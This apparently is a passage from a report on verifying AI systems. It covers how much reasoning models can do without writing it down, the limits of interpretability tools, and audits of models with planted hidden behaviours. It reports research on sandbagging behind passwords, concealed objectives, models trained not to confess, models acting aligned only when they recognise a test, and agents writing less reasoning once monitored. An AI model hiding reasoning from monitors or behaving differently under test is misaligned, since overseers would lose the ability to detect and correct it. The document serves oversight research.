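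Suppose a problem takes 300 steps that have to happen in order, and each layer of a model can carry out one. A model with 100 layers can do 100 steps before it has to write down an interim result and start again from the first layer, so it has to write down two interim results to solve the problem. Writing unrelated text instead wouldn't help. The model can use results from earlier tokens when it processes later ones, but only in a higher layer, so an unwritten chain ends after 100 steps however long the text is. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) uses this reasoning to argue that models have to write out their reasoning on sufficiently hard tasks.

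Filler tokens, such as a row of dots between the question and the answer, let a model do more computation in parallel but don't lengthen the chain of sequential steps. A hundred dots add a hundred columns of hidden states, all of the same height, but a dot carries no result back to the bottom layer. The extra parallel computation can help with a problem that splits into independent parts, such as searching a list for three numbers that add up to zero. It doesn't help with repeated squaring, the calculation in the verifiable delay functions described earlier, because each squaring needs the result of the one before.

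### What complexity theory adds

Complexity theorists can model a calculation as a circuit of simple gates. The circuit's depth is the length of the longest path from an input to an output, which is also the time the calculation would take if any number of gates could work in parallel. Hahn, Merrill, Liu and others have shown that a shallow circuit can reproduce one forward pass of a transformer with a fixed number of layers. As the input gets longer, the circuit's depth stays constant or grows only with the logarithm of the length, depending on the assumptions.

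Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) explain in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* that, if certain widely believed conjectures are true, such circuits can't solve some problems that an ordinary computer can solve in a reasonable time. One of these is planning in a Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model of a series of choices with partly random results. Written reasoning lifts the restriction because every token adds another pass through all the layers.

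The theorems describe what happens as problems grow without limit. They imply that some planning problems are too large for a given model to solve without writing down its reasoning, but they don't give the size at which this happens, which could be ten moves or ten thousand.

### Counting the steps

Brown-Cohen and colleagues at Google DeepMind defined opaque serial depth as the length of the longest path through a model's computation that doesn't pass through anything a person can read. Each step can combine at most two numbers, so adding 1,024 numbers takes ten steps, with the first producing 512 sums, the second 256, and so on. The researchers counted tokens as readable and calculated that the depth is at most 4,490 steps for the smallest Gemma 3 model, which has 1 billion parameters, and at most 11,662 for the largest, which has 27 billion.

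The true depth may be lower, because finding the shallowest circuit for a network is probably intractable. An upper bound is still the right estimate for a verifier who wants to rule something out. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also published a program that calculates a bound from a model's code in seconds, though its results for Gemma 3 are about 28% higher than their hand calculations. Larger models aren't always deeper. The program gave a depth of 4,096 for a mixture-of-experts model with 91 billion parameters and 11,268 for a Gemma 3 model with 12 billion.

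Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, count the steps somewhat differently, so their figures aren't directly comparable. For a standard transformer, they give this approximation:

depth ≈ L × (4 log₂ d + log₂ S + 17)

A model with L = 100 layers, d = 8,192 values in each hidden state and a text of S = 131,072 tokens has a depth of about 100 × (52 + 17 + 17), or 8,600. Doubling the number of layers would double the depth, but doubling the length of the text would add only 100 steps. Filler tokens can therefore add some depth, but a hundred dots after a long prompt would add almost none.

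By this measure, no open model that reasons in text has a depth above 17,000, and Sheffield and colleagues would be surprised if any closed model had more than twice that. A verifier can calculate the depth before training begins from the model's design, training method and planned use. Each step is only a single operation on two numbers, but a chain of 8,600 such steps, with billions of other operations running in parallel, still leaves room for a good deal of reasoning.

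### Feeding hidden states back

The bound depends on tokens being the only way back to the bottom of the stack. Some designs add another. In 2024 Hao and colleagues at Meta introduced COCONUT, in which the model reasons without picking tokens. It feeds its final hidden state straight back in as the next input, so a chain of steps can continue from one pass to the next with nothing written. Looped transformers instead send the hidden state through the same layers several times before producing a token. For the 100-layer example, these changes would have roughly the following effects:

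| Design | Longest unwritten chain |
|---|---|
| Standard transformer | 8,600 steps |
| Looped transformer, four loops | 34,400 steps |
| Hidden state fed back 1,000 times | 8.6 million steps |
| Recurrent network, which passes a state from token to token | Grows in proportion to the length of the text |
| Memory of hidden states that lasts between conversations | No fixed limit |

Loops matter because an operator can add them much more easily than layers. A loop isn't a problem in itself, since 60 layers run twice are about as deep as 120 layers run once.

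For other designs, the answer depends on what counts as readable. DiffusionGemma, a Google model, drafts many tokens at once and revises them over up to 48 rounds. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* puts its maximum depth at 28.6 times that of the comparable Gemma 4 model if people can't interpret the intermediate drafts, and 1.1 times if they can. The model usually stops after 12 to 16 rounds, which reduces the higher figure by about two-thirds.

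Ordinary models can also write reasoning that people can't understand. Sheffield and colleagues count a token as readable if the model first learned to produce it by imitating material that people understand, even if later training turns the reasoning into gibberish. They chose this rule so that a developer could apply it before training. Under this rule, a model that writes gibberish can have the same depth as one that writes clear English. Brown-Cohen and colleagues add that a transformer could, in theory, hide a calculation undetectably in ordinary-looking text. The bound limits how much reasoning can go unwritten, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone can understand what the model wrote.

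### What models gain from filler tokens

Early experiments suggested that models couldn't use filler. In 2023 Lanham and colleagues replaced the written reasoning of commercial models with dots and found no benefit. In 2024 Pfau and colleagues showed that small transformers could learn to use filler on problems with parallel parts, but only after training designed for the task. By 2025 Greenblatt found that the strongest commercial models benefited without any such training. With 300 counting tokens, Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on questions that required three linked facts rose from 18% to 34%.

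Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, tested 13 models on synthetic problems. They turned off written reasoning, showed each model ten worked examples, and inserted the numbers from 1 to 100 between each question and its answer. The filler was the same every time, so it gave a reader no information about any particular problem. These are some of the results:

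| Model | Multi-step arithmetic, without and with filler | Four-digit multiplication, without and with filler |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8%, 57.0% | 71.8%, 81.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 31.5%, 40.2% | 61.0%, 65.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0%, 61.7% | 96.0%, 97.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5%, 32.7% | 70.6%, 77.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 13.6%, 14.1% | 77.0%, 82.7% |
| GLM-5 | 11.9%, 13.4% | 42.2%, 39.2% |
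| Qwen3-235B | 11.0%, 9.7% | 69.6%, 69.2% |

Claude Opus 4.6 had the largest gain, from 61.7% to 91.7% on arithmetic. But the researchers couldn't insert the filler themselves in that case, and they warn that selection effects may have distorted the result.

A model that gains nothing from filler in one test may still be able to use it. Qwen3-235B got no benefit from counting tokens in this comparison, but all 17 kinds of filler improved its accuracy at counting the variables in a piece of code. On multiplication, the kinds of filler that helped most when the prompt had no worked examples did harm when it had ten. A verifier would have to try many combinations of task, filler and prompt before concluding that a model can't use filler.

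Filler can improve a model's accuracy even when the model doesn't use it to work on the question. In one multiplication test, filler still helped Qwen3-235B when Baherwani and colleagues prevented the filler positions from accessing the question. Some of the benefit must therefore come from other effects, such as changes in where the model directs its attention.

They also tested whether filler could help the model with a second task. They instructed Opus 4.5 to withhold the product whenever it was odd. The model withheld 33.5% of odd products without filler and 44.5% with filler, while its accuracy on the other problems stayed the same. Filler gave no significant gain for two conditions that were more complicated. The model was following an explicit instruction, so the test shows a modest capacity for unwritten work, not an attempt to evade a monitor.

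Training models to do more of this has had mixed results. Baherwani and colleagues found that reinforcement learning changed which filler Qwen3-235B preferred but produced no lasting benefit. They also tried to train the model to work on one problem while writing about another, but it never learned to do so. Aichberger and Hochreiter had more success with small models and school-level math problems in *Unlocking the Working Memory of Large Language Models for Latent Reasoning* (2026). They added fixed blocks of special tokens after the question and first trained the model to predict a written reasoning step after each block. They then dropped the written steps and trained it only on the answer. The method did at least as well as existing methods that feed hidden states back into the model. Because the model processes all the blocks in a single pass, the method adds almost no serial depth,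 so a developer could adopt it without noticeably changing the depth they report.

### What researchers found at the filler positions

In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Verdun and Marks (2026) examined the internals of two open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, as they worked on four tasks with filler. Each task had known intermediate results. For example, one question asked for the sum of the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon, so a model had to retrieve 74 and 6 before adding them.

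Filler helped both models, but more on some tasks than others. On a system of equations, DeepSeek V3's accuracy rose from 31% to 61% and Kimi K2's from 18% to 36%. On sums of two facts, DeepSeek V3 improved only from 21% to 24%, and Kimi K2 from 27% to 36%. Dots, numbers in order and letters in order worked about equally well, but scrambled sequences helped less, and filler placed before the question didn't help. Filler also helped when Kimi K2.5, a later version trained to reason, wrote it itself. Writing 25 counting tokens raised its accuracy on the equations from 29% to 46%.

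To see what the models were computing, Brauer and colleagues translated the hidden states at the filler positions into the tokens they most resembled. Another AI model, given the 50 strongest candidates, correctly identified the intermediate results in 82% to 94% of cases. Without that model's help, the correct value was among the top two candidates in 35% to 85% of cases. When DeepSeek V3 added two numerical facts, the first number tended to appear early in the filler and the second later, followed by their sum just before the answer. When it got the answer wrong, both numbers still appeared but the sum was missing.

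The answers also depended on these states. Brauer and colleagues took pairs of questions and copied the states at the filler positions from the first question to the second. With 100 dots, this moved the first question's answer from about 96th to 11th among the model's candidate answers to the second question, and the model gave that answer 13% of the time.

The experiment with equations supports the serial-depth argument but also shows how loose the bound is. With filler, intermediate results appeared in the same order of layers as in a single pass without it, but were spread across more positions. This looked more like one forward pass with extra space than like a written derivation. Yet accuracy doubled with almost no added depth, so the models already had enough layers for these problems and were failing for some other reason.

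### How hard a problem can a model solve without writing?

The most recent measurements come from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organization that tests models before their release. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report that many of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than the researchers expected. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) presents the findings to a wider audience.

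AISI gave models math problems and allowed no written working. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news account of the findings. The limit for the models AISI had tested before was about six minutes. These times are estimates of how hard the problems are for people, so they can't be converted into a number of steps inside the model.

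Constantin (2026) reported in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that when Astra came out in September, safety researchers said it did less of its reasoning in visible text. Some reports suggested that it was a looped transformer. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said that the depth of Astra's computation was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Sheffield and colleagues think that OpenAI's models just before Astra may have been somewhat shallower than GPT-4, in which case Astra could be two or three times as deep as they were. Outsiders can't calculate Astra's depth without knowing its design.

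If that estimate is right, depth grew by a factor of two or three at most, while the difficulty of the problems, measured in human time, grew more than sixfold. The two scales measure different things, but the comparison suggests that a depth limit is a poor guide to what a model can work out within it. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) supports this, finding that models reason better without writing after some design changes, but also simply when their initial training makes them better at predicting text. Developers want that improvement anyway, so OpenAI expects more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their written reasoning.

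Developers can also train models to skip written steps. Deng and colleagues removed the steps gradually during training, and their model solved more than 50% of a set of school math problems with no visible reasoning. Like filler, this training doesn't change the model's depth.

### What the written reasoning leaves out

Depth helps explain why models so often fail to mention the hints in the experiments described at the beginning. A model needs very few steps to pick up a planted answer and favor it, so it can do this within one forward pass without having to write the hint down.

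In Chen and colleagues' tests, the rate at which models admitted to using a hint was often below 20%, but Brauer and colleagues note that it was substantially higher in other settings. The rate depends on the kind of hint and the model, so it can't serve as a general estimate of how much today's models leave out of their written reasoning.

A model may also settle on an answer well before its text reveals it. In 2026 Boppana and colleagues found that they could read a model's final answer from its hidden states much earlier in its reasoning than a monitor could detect it from the text. Much of what the model writes after settling on an answer may have little to do with how it reached that answer.

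AISI also tested whether models could leave certain content out of their written reasoning when told to. Recent models did this better than earlier ones, but still had trouble keeping it up over tens of thousands of words. 凤凰网科技 notes that the models were following explicit instructions and that AISI gives no figures for how often such omissions occur in normal use. According to the same article, OpenAI found in its own tests that agents wrote noticeably less reasoning after learning they were being monitored.

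### Long calculations and short thoughts

A verifier who knows a model's design can rule out unwritten chains of reasoning above a certain length. In the 100-layer example, the model cannot have carried out a chain of more than about 8,600 dependent steps without putting some result into its text. This limit holds for answers of up to 131,072 tokens, including the prompt, as long as the design is as declared and only text is fed back to the first layer. Rerunning the declared model, as in the checks on inference, would help establish both conditions.

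This claim is useful against misbehavior that requires a lot of reasoning. In 2025, Emmons and colleagues tested models on tasks they could do well only by writing out their reasoning. Brown-Cohen and colleagues report that the models had difficulty evading a monitor while still doing the task well. AISI's researchers also think that monitoring remains useful, especially where misbehavior is hard to conceal or requires long reasoning.

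But a consequential thought may be short, so the bound can't support the claim that every consequential thought was written down. A hidden preference can also persist without being written down. Suppose a model's training leads it to favor one supplier, and a company asks it for 50 purchasing reports. Each forward pass can arrive at the same preference from the same parameters and much the same prompt. All 50 reports could then favor that supplier without mentioning the preference, and none would require a chain of unwritten reasoning close to the model's depth limit.

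## Can interpretability show that nothing else is going on inside a model?

A verifier who can run a model may be able to find a short hidden thought, such as the preference for one supplier, in the model's activations, which are the numbers each layer computes as the model processes text. The verifier can record them easily, because a prompt can be rerun as often as necessary, but working out what they mean is hard.

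Researchers can find a process using evidence about that process alone. When Brauer and colleagues looked for intermediate results at the filler tokens, for example, they could ignore everything else. They would have had to account for everything that influenced the answers to show that nothing else of consequence happened. Interpretability methods differ in how much they leave unaccounted for, and some don't measure that amount.

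### Probes

A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's activations. Researchers collect activations from examples they have labeled, such as honest and deceptive answers, and fit a list of weights *w* so that the score *w* · *h*, where *h* is the hidden state, is high for deceptive answers and low for honest ones. With 8,192 values in the hidden state, as in the earlier 100-layer example, each score takes only about 16,000 operations, so a verifier could check every token.

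Such a probe measures one direction in a space of 8,192 dimensions. It leaves whatever the model does in the other 8,191 unexplained and gives no estimate of how much that is. Researchers can measure how often a probe misses new examples of what it was trained to find, but that miss rate applies only to similar examples. A deception probe might miss the supplier preference entirely if the model doesn't represent it as deceptive.

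Probes can also respond to features other than the one they are meant to detect. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tried probes on models that some of the team had trained to underperform in tests. The probes correctly indicated deception in one such model across many tasks and were much more effective than reading transcripts. But they also raised false alarms because of harmless habits that the team had trained into some models, such as overusing double negatives.

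### Sparse dictionaries and the missing 5%

A sparse dictionary describes the whole activation. Researchers train a second network, often a sparse autoencoder, to rebuild each activation from a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. Ideally, each feature has a meaning that people can recognize, such as "this is a math problem". For an activation *x*, the result is

*x* = *a*₁*d*₁ + *a*₂*d*₂ + … + *e*

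where each *d* is the direction of a feature, each *a* is how strongly that feature is active, and *e* is the error. The error is the unexplained remainder. Researchers usually report its average squared size as a share of the variance in the activations.

Bushnaq (2024) estimated in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that, because of this remainder, inserting one of the best dictionaries available in 2024 at a single layer usually made a language model predict text only as well as a model trained with less than a tenth or a hundredth of the computation. Papers often reported the loss (the model's prediction error) on a linear scale, which made the damage look small.

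Anthropic later published figures for a production model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) used cross-layer transcoders, which are dictionaries of features that reconstruct the outputs of a model's MLP blocks. These blocks are the part of each layer that processes every token separately. The reconstruction error was about 11.5% for an 18-layer research model, using a dictionary of 10 million features, and 21.7% for Haiku, using 30 million. The error fell as the dictionaries grew.

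Even a much smaller error could be harmful. Suppose a hidden state contains only two numbers. The first records the topic of a report and is either 9.75 or −9.75. The second records which supplier to recommend and is either 2.24 or −2.24. If each number is equally likely to be positive or negative, independently of the other, their variances are about 95 and 5. A dictionary that reconstructs the first number perfectly and replaces the second with zero explains 95% of the variance. But if the next layer uses the sign of the second number to choose between suppliers A and B, the missing 5% determines every recommendation.

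The percentage limits the size of the remainder but not its effect. An error with 5% of the squared size has about 22% of the size, and later layers can amplify it by an amount that depends on their training.

A dictionary can miss a rare process even more easily. Suppose a trigger appears at one token in 10,000 and changes the activation there by an amount as large as a typical activation. This change adds only about 0.01% to the activations' average squared size, so a dictionary could explain 99.99% of the variance without containing a feature for the trigger.

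Someone also has to read the features. Anthropic's largest dictionary for Claude 3.5 Haiku averaged 235 active features per token, so a 1,000-token answer would involve 235,000 feature activations. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), researchers complain that many features concern only syntax or word choice. They tried averaging the model's activations over a whole message before applying a dictionary. An AI judge preferred the resulting features as a description of the message 77% of the time, but it could use them to pick the message out of a set of ten only 74% of the time, compared with 95% for ordinary features. Averaging would also shrink a signal at a single token in a 1,000-token message to a thousandth of its size.

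### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph traces how features led to a particular token. Ameisen and colleagues first replaced a model's MLP blocks with their dictionary. For the 18-layer model, the replacement predicted the same next token on 50% of test prompts. The test prompts excluded any that the original model got wrong or that were easy for it. To study a single prompt, the researchers then added the replacement's errors back so that every number matched the original model's. Each error appears in the graph as a separate node that influences later features but has no inputs, so nobody can trace its origin.

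This makes the remainder explicit, and Ameisen and colleagues measure it with two scores. The replacement score is the share of influence on the answer that they can trace to the prompt entirely through features. The completeness score gives partial credit by measuring how much of the input to the most important nodes comes from features rather than errors. One example graph scored 0.61 for replacement and 0.80 for completeness, so 39% of the influence on the answer started in errors. In *Automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting*, simplified graphs for two easy questions about capitals averaged 0.53 for replacement and 0.83 for completeness.

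A full graph can have millions of connections, so researchers must trim it to read it. On one prompt about an acronym, a graph with 236 nodes had a completeness score of 0.87. Trimming it to 55 nodes reduced the score to 0.70. The smaller graph is easier to follow but leaves more unexplained.

The scores also don't cover the parts of the computation that the method holds fixed or leaves out. The graphs treat the model's attention, which determines what information moves between tokens, as fixed. When Claude 3.5 Haiku was asked to choose the year World War II ended from three options, the graph showed that it answered B because a feature had marked B as correct, but not how the model determined that 1945 was the correct year. The graphs also leave out inactive features by default, although a model may give a false answer because something suppressed its "can't answer" features.

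For a verifier, the most concerning example is a prompt that asked for malware in scrambled capitals. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace what had led the model to refuse. The prompt was unlike the text they had trained the dictionary on. Dictionaries tend to work worst on unusual prompts, so they could miss a hidden process that responds only to such prompts.

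Reducing the errors to zero on the training text wouldn't be enough, because the dictionary might compute the same numbers by different steps. Ameisen and colleagues tested this by altering activations in the original model and its replacement. The effects were reasonably similar one layer later, but the differences grew considerably over further layers. Researchers have since reproduced attribution graphs on several models but could explain only a minority of prompts, according to the July 2025 edition of the newsletter *AI Safety at the Frontier*.

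A stricter test of completeness checks whether a circuit, a set of model parts that performs a task, contains every part the model uses for that task. *An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics* explains a version by Wang and colleagues, in which researchers remove the same parts from the circuit and the whole model and compare the results. Suppose a model can recognize a favored supplier by its name or its address, and the researchers have found only the mechanism for names. Their circuit may perform as well as the model until they remove that mechanism from both. The circuit then fails, but the model still recognizes the supplier by its address, which shows that the circuit is incomplete.

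To pass this test fully, a circuit has to match the model whichever of the circuit's parts the researchers remove. A circuit with 55 parts has 2⁵⁵, or about 3.6 × 10¹⁶, combinations of parts to remove, so researchers can try only a few. The result can also depend on whether they replace a removed part's output with zero or with values from other prompts. Even a perfect score would apply only to the chosen task.

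### Searching models with planted secrets

No method can yet account for everything inside a large model, so researchers have tested how often auditors find something the researchers planted there. In 2025, Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit known biases in the system that scored its answers, and to conceal this. Four teams audited the model without being told what it had been trained to do, and three found out. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) points out that success relied heavily on samples of the training data, and that the team without them failed. An outside verifier might also lack such samples, because developers guard their training data closely.

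Newer tools may reduce this dependence. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) introduces a method for translating activations into ordinary text. One network describes an activation, and another tries to rebuild the activation from the description. The May and June 2026 edition of *AI Safety at the Frontier* reports that AI agents with this tool identified the root cause of the same kind of hidden objective without any training data.

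Anthropic also used the method before releasing Claude Opus 4.6. In 10 of 16 evaluations, the method indicated in more than 5% of cases that the model suspected it was being tested. In seven of those 10, the model never wrote this suspicion down. The rate was 4% in ordinary conversations used as a control. The method can therefore reveal unwritten thoughts, but a verifier couldn't distinguish a thought that occurred in 1% of cases from the 4% background rate.

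The largest test so far is *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave each version of Llama 3.3 70B one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. Some models learned the behavior from documents that described it and others from sample conversations. The researchers then trained each model not to confess, using either a weaker or a stronger method, which produced 56 models in all. An AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools. A run counted as a success if any of the agent's ten final guesses was right.

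With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best additional tool raised this to 58.0%. It had another AI model write many varied openings, which the model under investigation continued as raw text outside the chat format. Tools that used the model's internals, including sparse dictionaries, did less well:

| How the model learned the behavior | Training against confession | Average effect of internal tools, compared with chat alone |
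|---|---|---|
| Documents | Weaker | Success rose from 40.2% to 46.9% |
| Conversations | Weaker | Little change |
| Documents | Stronger | 3.5 percentage points lower |
| Conversations | Stronger | 3.8 percentage points lower |

The tools could lower the success rate by giving the agent false leads. In other cases, the agent had the right evidence but didn't understand it. For example, one model wrote code that passed particular tests without solving the problem. The dictionary turned up features about competitive programming, but the agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code. So an auditor can miss a process even when the features capture it.

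These success rates can be used to estimate roughly how much a failed search should lower a verifier's suspicion. If a verifier initially thinks there is a 20% chance that a model has a hidden behavior, a failed search with the best tool lowers that to about 10%. On the models that were hardest to audit, the average success rate across tools was 22.2%, and a failed search at that rate would lower the chance only to about 16%. Both estimates assume that auditors never report a hidden behavior in a model that has none. AuditBench can't test this assumption, because all 56 models had a hidden behavior and the agent always made ten guesses.

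Repeating the search may help less than you would expect from the average success rate. At the average rate for chat alone, the chance that 16 independent searches would all fail is about 1 in 1,100. But the agent found one model's bias against AI regulation in only one of 16 runs, and at that rate 16 searches would all fail 36% of the time. A tool may find some behaviors almost every time and others almost never, and the verifier doesn't know which kind to expect.

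Taylor and colleagues did include innocent models. One team prepared five models, three of them innocent and two that underperformed on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. A second team had 160 person-hours to identify the underperforming models using transcripts, prompts and probes. It classified only one of the five correctly, missing one underperforming model and wrongly flagging all three innocent ones. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, it classified two correctly. Five models are too few to give reliable error rates, and the first team had designed them to mislead. On the other hand, Sheshadri and colleagues warn that behaviors planted by narrow training, like those in AuditBench, may be easier to find than ones that arise more diffusely.

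Removing the behavior was easier than detecting it. Training on a single correct answer restored the full performance of both underperforming models. It sometimes improved the other models too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been underperforming. Like a memory wipe in a data center, such training could be useful even if it detects nothing. But a model that hides its abilities for some other reason may be harder to retrain than one with a password, and a verifier would have to know which abilities to train for.

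### Assuming the worst about the remainder

A verifier doesn't have to understand the remainder if assuming the worst about it still leads to an acceptable conclusion. The bound from power meters worked this way. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross et al., 2024) applied the idea to small models trained to find the largest number in a list.

The simplest way to prove such a model's accuracy is to run it on every possible list. There are about 16.8 million lists of four numbers between 0 and 63, few enough for a computer to check. But a language model with a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens could receive about 6 × 10⁵¹ different ten-token prompts, which is too many to check. A good explanation of how the model works shortens the proof by letting the verifier treat many inputs together. Wherever the explanation leaves a gap, the proof assumes the worst possible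 value, so the model is guaranteed to be at least as accurate as the proof shows. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes such proofs as a way to test explanations too, since more faithful explanations give shorter proofs and tighter guarantees.

The main obstacle is that small unexplained effects add up. Suppose the correct answer leads the next best by 6 points, and 100 unexplained parts of the model can each change that lead by up to 0.1. In the worst case they all reduce it, by 10 points in total, so the verifier can't prove that the correct answer stays ahead. If their directions were random, the total change would typically be about 1 point. Gross and colleagues call this problem "compounding structureless errors". They studied only one-layer models without MLP blocks, and left larger models and more complex tasks to future work.

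A guarantee of average accuracy also permits exceptions. A model guaranteed to be right on 99% of the 16.8 million lists could still be wrong on 168,000 of them, and a single list is enough to serve as a hidden trigger.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, is looking for a standard less strict than proof. Its heuristic explanations would assume that quantities inside a network are unrelated unless there is a known reason to think otherwise. In the example, such an explanation would estimate a shift of about 1 instead of 10. Filan (2023) discussed one application, mechanistic anomaly detection, with ARC researcher Mark Xu. The verifier would explain why a model behaves as it does on trusted inputs and raise an alarm whenever an output seemed to have a different cause, without needing a description of the hidden process.

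ARC has also tried to estimate the probability of outputs that are too rare to find by testing. If a model misbehaves on one input in a billion, a million random tests have a 0.1% chance of catching it. According to FAR.AI's summary of the talk *Low probability estimation*, methods that use a model's internals did better than simple random sampling. The researchers have since turned to simpler networks with random weights. They conjecture that, for anything random sampling can estimate, a method based on the network's structure can do at least as well.

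The main question is whether the assumption of independence holds when it matters. Training, or a person, might have arranged the 100 small shifts to push the same way, and cryptographers have designed backdoors that no efficient search could find. *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* raises a related objection about scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own aims. Scheming may not affect the model's measured performance, so an explanation focused on performance could leave it out. ARC would need explanations that reliably include scheming without also covering countless irrelevant details. In a later comment, a researcher who had returned to ARC wrote that it had much clearer answers to most of these questions in 2026 than a year earlier. *Returning to ARC*, by the center's new executive director, still describes the agenda as "an ambitious bet".

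### The laboratories' changing aims

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, once compared the goal of interpretability to a very accurate MRI that would "fully reveal the inner workings" of a model. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the company's interpretability team long pursued this kind of complete understanding but shifted its priorities substantially over the past year. The team now concentrates on work likely to improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as catching misbehavior that a model doesn't put into words and finding its causes.

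One reason for the change is that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. The team therefore considers it more urgent to read activations directly, though it no longer puts most of its effort into explaining all of them. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar move by December 2025, when Nanda, Engels and colleagues reported in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that they had turned from ambitious reverse engineering to problems on which they could measure progress.

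The startup Goodfire is more optimistic about understanding whole models. In October 2026, Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argued that researchers can understand most of a model's own neurons without first training a dictionary. In preliminary audits of the open model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of neuron poles (the positive or negative side of a neuron) had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% were not yet understood. Cammarata presents this as a working hypothesis and says the percentages depend on where one draws the line between one job and several. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI's chief executive took a particular interest in this work while OpenAI and Goodfire discussed an acquisition or partnership.

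A remainder of 2% to 4% would be a great improvement, but it isn't comparable with the 21.7% error for Claude 3.5 Haiku, because the first is a percentage of neuron poles and the second is a percentage of variance. Qwen3-32B has about 1.6 million neurons, so the remainder would still include at least 65,000 poles, any of which could matter. A verifier would also need to know how the neurons combine and how the model directs its attention.

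A related Goodfire result has the same limitation. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) cites Goodfire's finding that removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations in mixture-of-experts models increases the loss by only 2.9%. That figure is an average over test data, so the removal could still have a large effect on a few prompts. testingthewaters praises the research but notes that one original aim of interpretability was to anticipate new and unexpected behavior. A verifier who knows what a neuron usually does may still not know what it does on the rare prompt that triggers a hidden process.

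## Which negative claims can be proved at all?

When a search finds nothing, a better tool might still find something. For some negative claims, no tool can help, because the evidence would be the same whether the claim was true or false.

### When the evidence is the same either way

Suppose an operator has registered a cluster of 100,000 chips, and inspectors can question the operator and rerun any of the cluster's work. The operator may have no other chips, or it may have another 10,000 training a model in a building that the inspectors don't know about, with no connection to the registered cluster. The cluster does the same work in both cases, and the operator gives the same answers. The inspectors therefore receive the same hashes, logs and proofs, and can't use them to determine whether the second building exists.

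*Post-Audit Mirage* (2026), a paper on auditing AI agents before deployment, applies a standard statistical argument to such cases. Whatever rule the auditor follows, the probabilities of clearing the operator (*p*), accusing it (*q*), and giving no verdict (*r*) are the same in both cases. An auditor is wrong to clear an operator that has hidden chips or to accuse one that doesn't. Since *p* + *q* = 1 − *r*, at least one of *p* and *q* must be (1 − *r*)/2 or more. An auditor who gives no verdict 20% of the time will therefore be wrong at least 40% of the time in one of the two cases. Faster computers or stronger cryptography would not lower this minimum.

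A hidden job often leaves some trace, so the evidence may differ slightly with and without the job. Statisticians measure this difference by the total variation distance, the most that any test's probability of raising an alarm can differ between the two cases. If the distance is 2%, a test with a false-alarm rate of 1% can detect at most 3% of hidden jobs.

Tests of a model's behavior have the same weakness. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a version of Llama 3 that researchers built to behave like a well-aligned model when it recognized a test and to follow a different policy otherwise. Running more tests that the model recognized could not have exposed the different policy. The example shows that such a model is possible, but it doesn't show that developers are likely to produce one by accident. The paper recommends also observing a model's internal state,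 which gives an auditor a new kind of evidence.

### Capacity, isolation and deadlines

To rule out a hidden job, inspectors need at least one fact that doesn't come from the operator's messages. That fact could be the total capacity of the hardware, as in compute accounting. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes building such an account from verified receipts for every workload. The receipts can rule out a hidden run only in data centers whose capacity somebody has established independently.

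Hidden hardware can also help known hardware cheat. *Secure Memory Erasure in the Presence of Man-in-the-Middle Attackers* (Trujillo-Rasua, 2019) proves that no protocol for secure erasure, the memory-filling test described earlier, works if a helper can be as close to the verifier as the device itself. For any exchange that the device could pass, a dishonest device can give its secret keys to a helper beside it, and the helper can send the same messages at the same times. The verifier sees an identical exchange and concludes that the device has erased its memory, although the device has stored none of the test data.

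Isolation prevents this by cutting the device off from helpers. In a data center, isolation would require a guarded enclosure with a tap on every cable. A hidden job could still run inside, but inspectors would know that any answers came from hardware in the enclosure, where they can count the chips.

A deadline can replace isolation if potential helpers are far enough away. Trujillo-Rasua proved that one protocol is secure if every helper is at least *c*Δ/2 from the verifier, where Δ is the time allowed for an answer and *c* is the speed of the signal. At the speed of light, a one-microsecond deadline excludes helpers more than 150 meters away, and a one-millisecond deadline excludes only those more than 150 kilometers away.

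Neither deadline would rule out a server in the next rack. If that rack is 3 meters away, light makes the round trip in 20 nanoseconds, which would be hard to notice among normal variations in response time. The longer delay that Cankaya expects from a neighboring server comes from network equipment, not from the speed of light, so a verifier who relies on it also has to check how the machines are connected.

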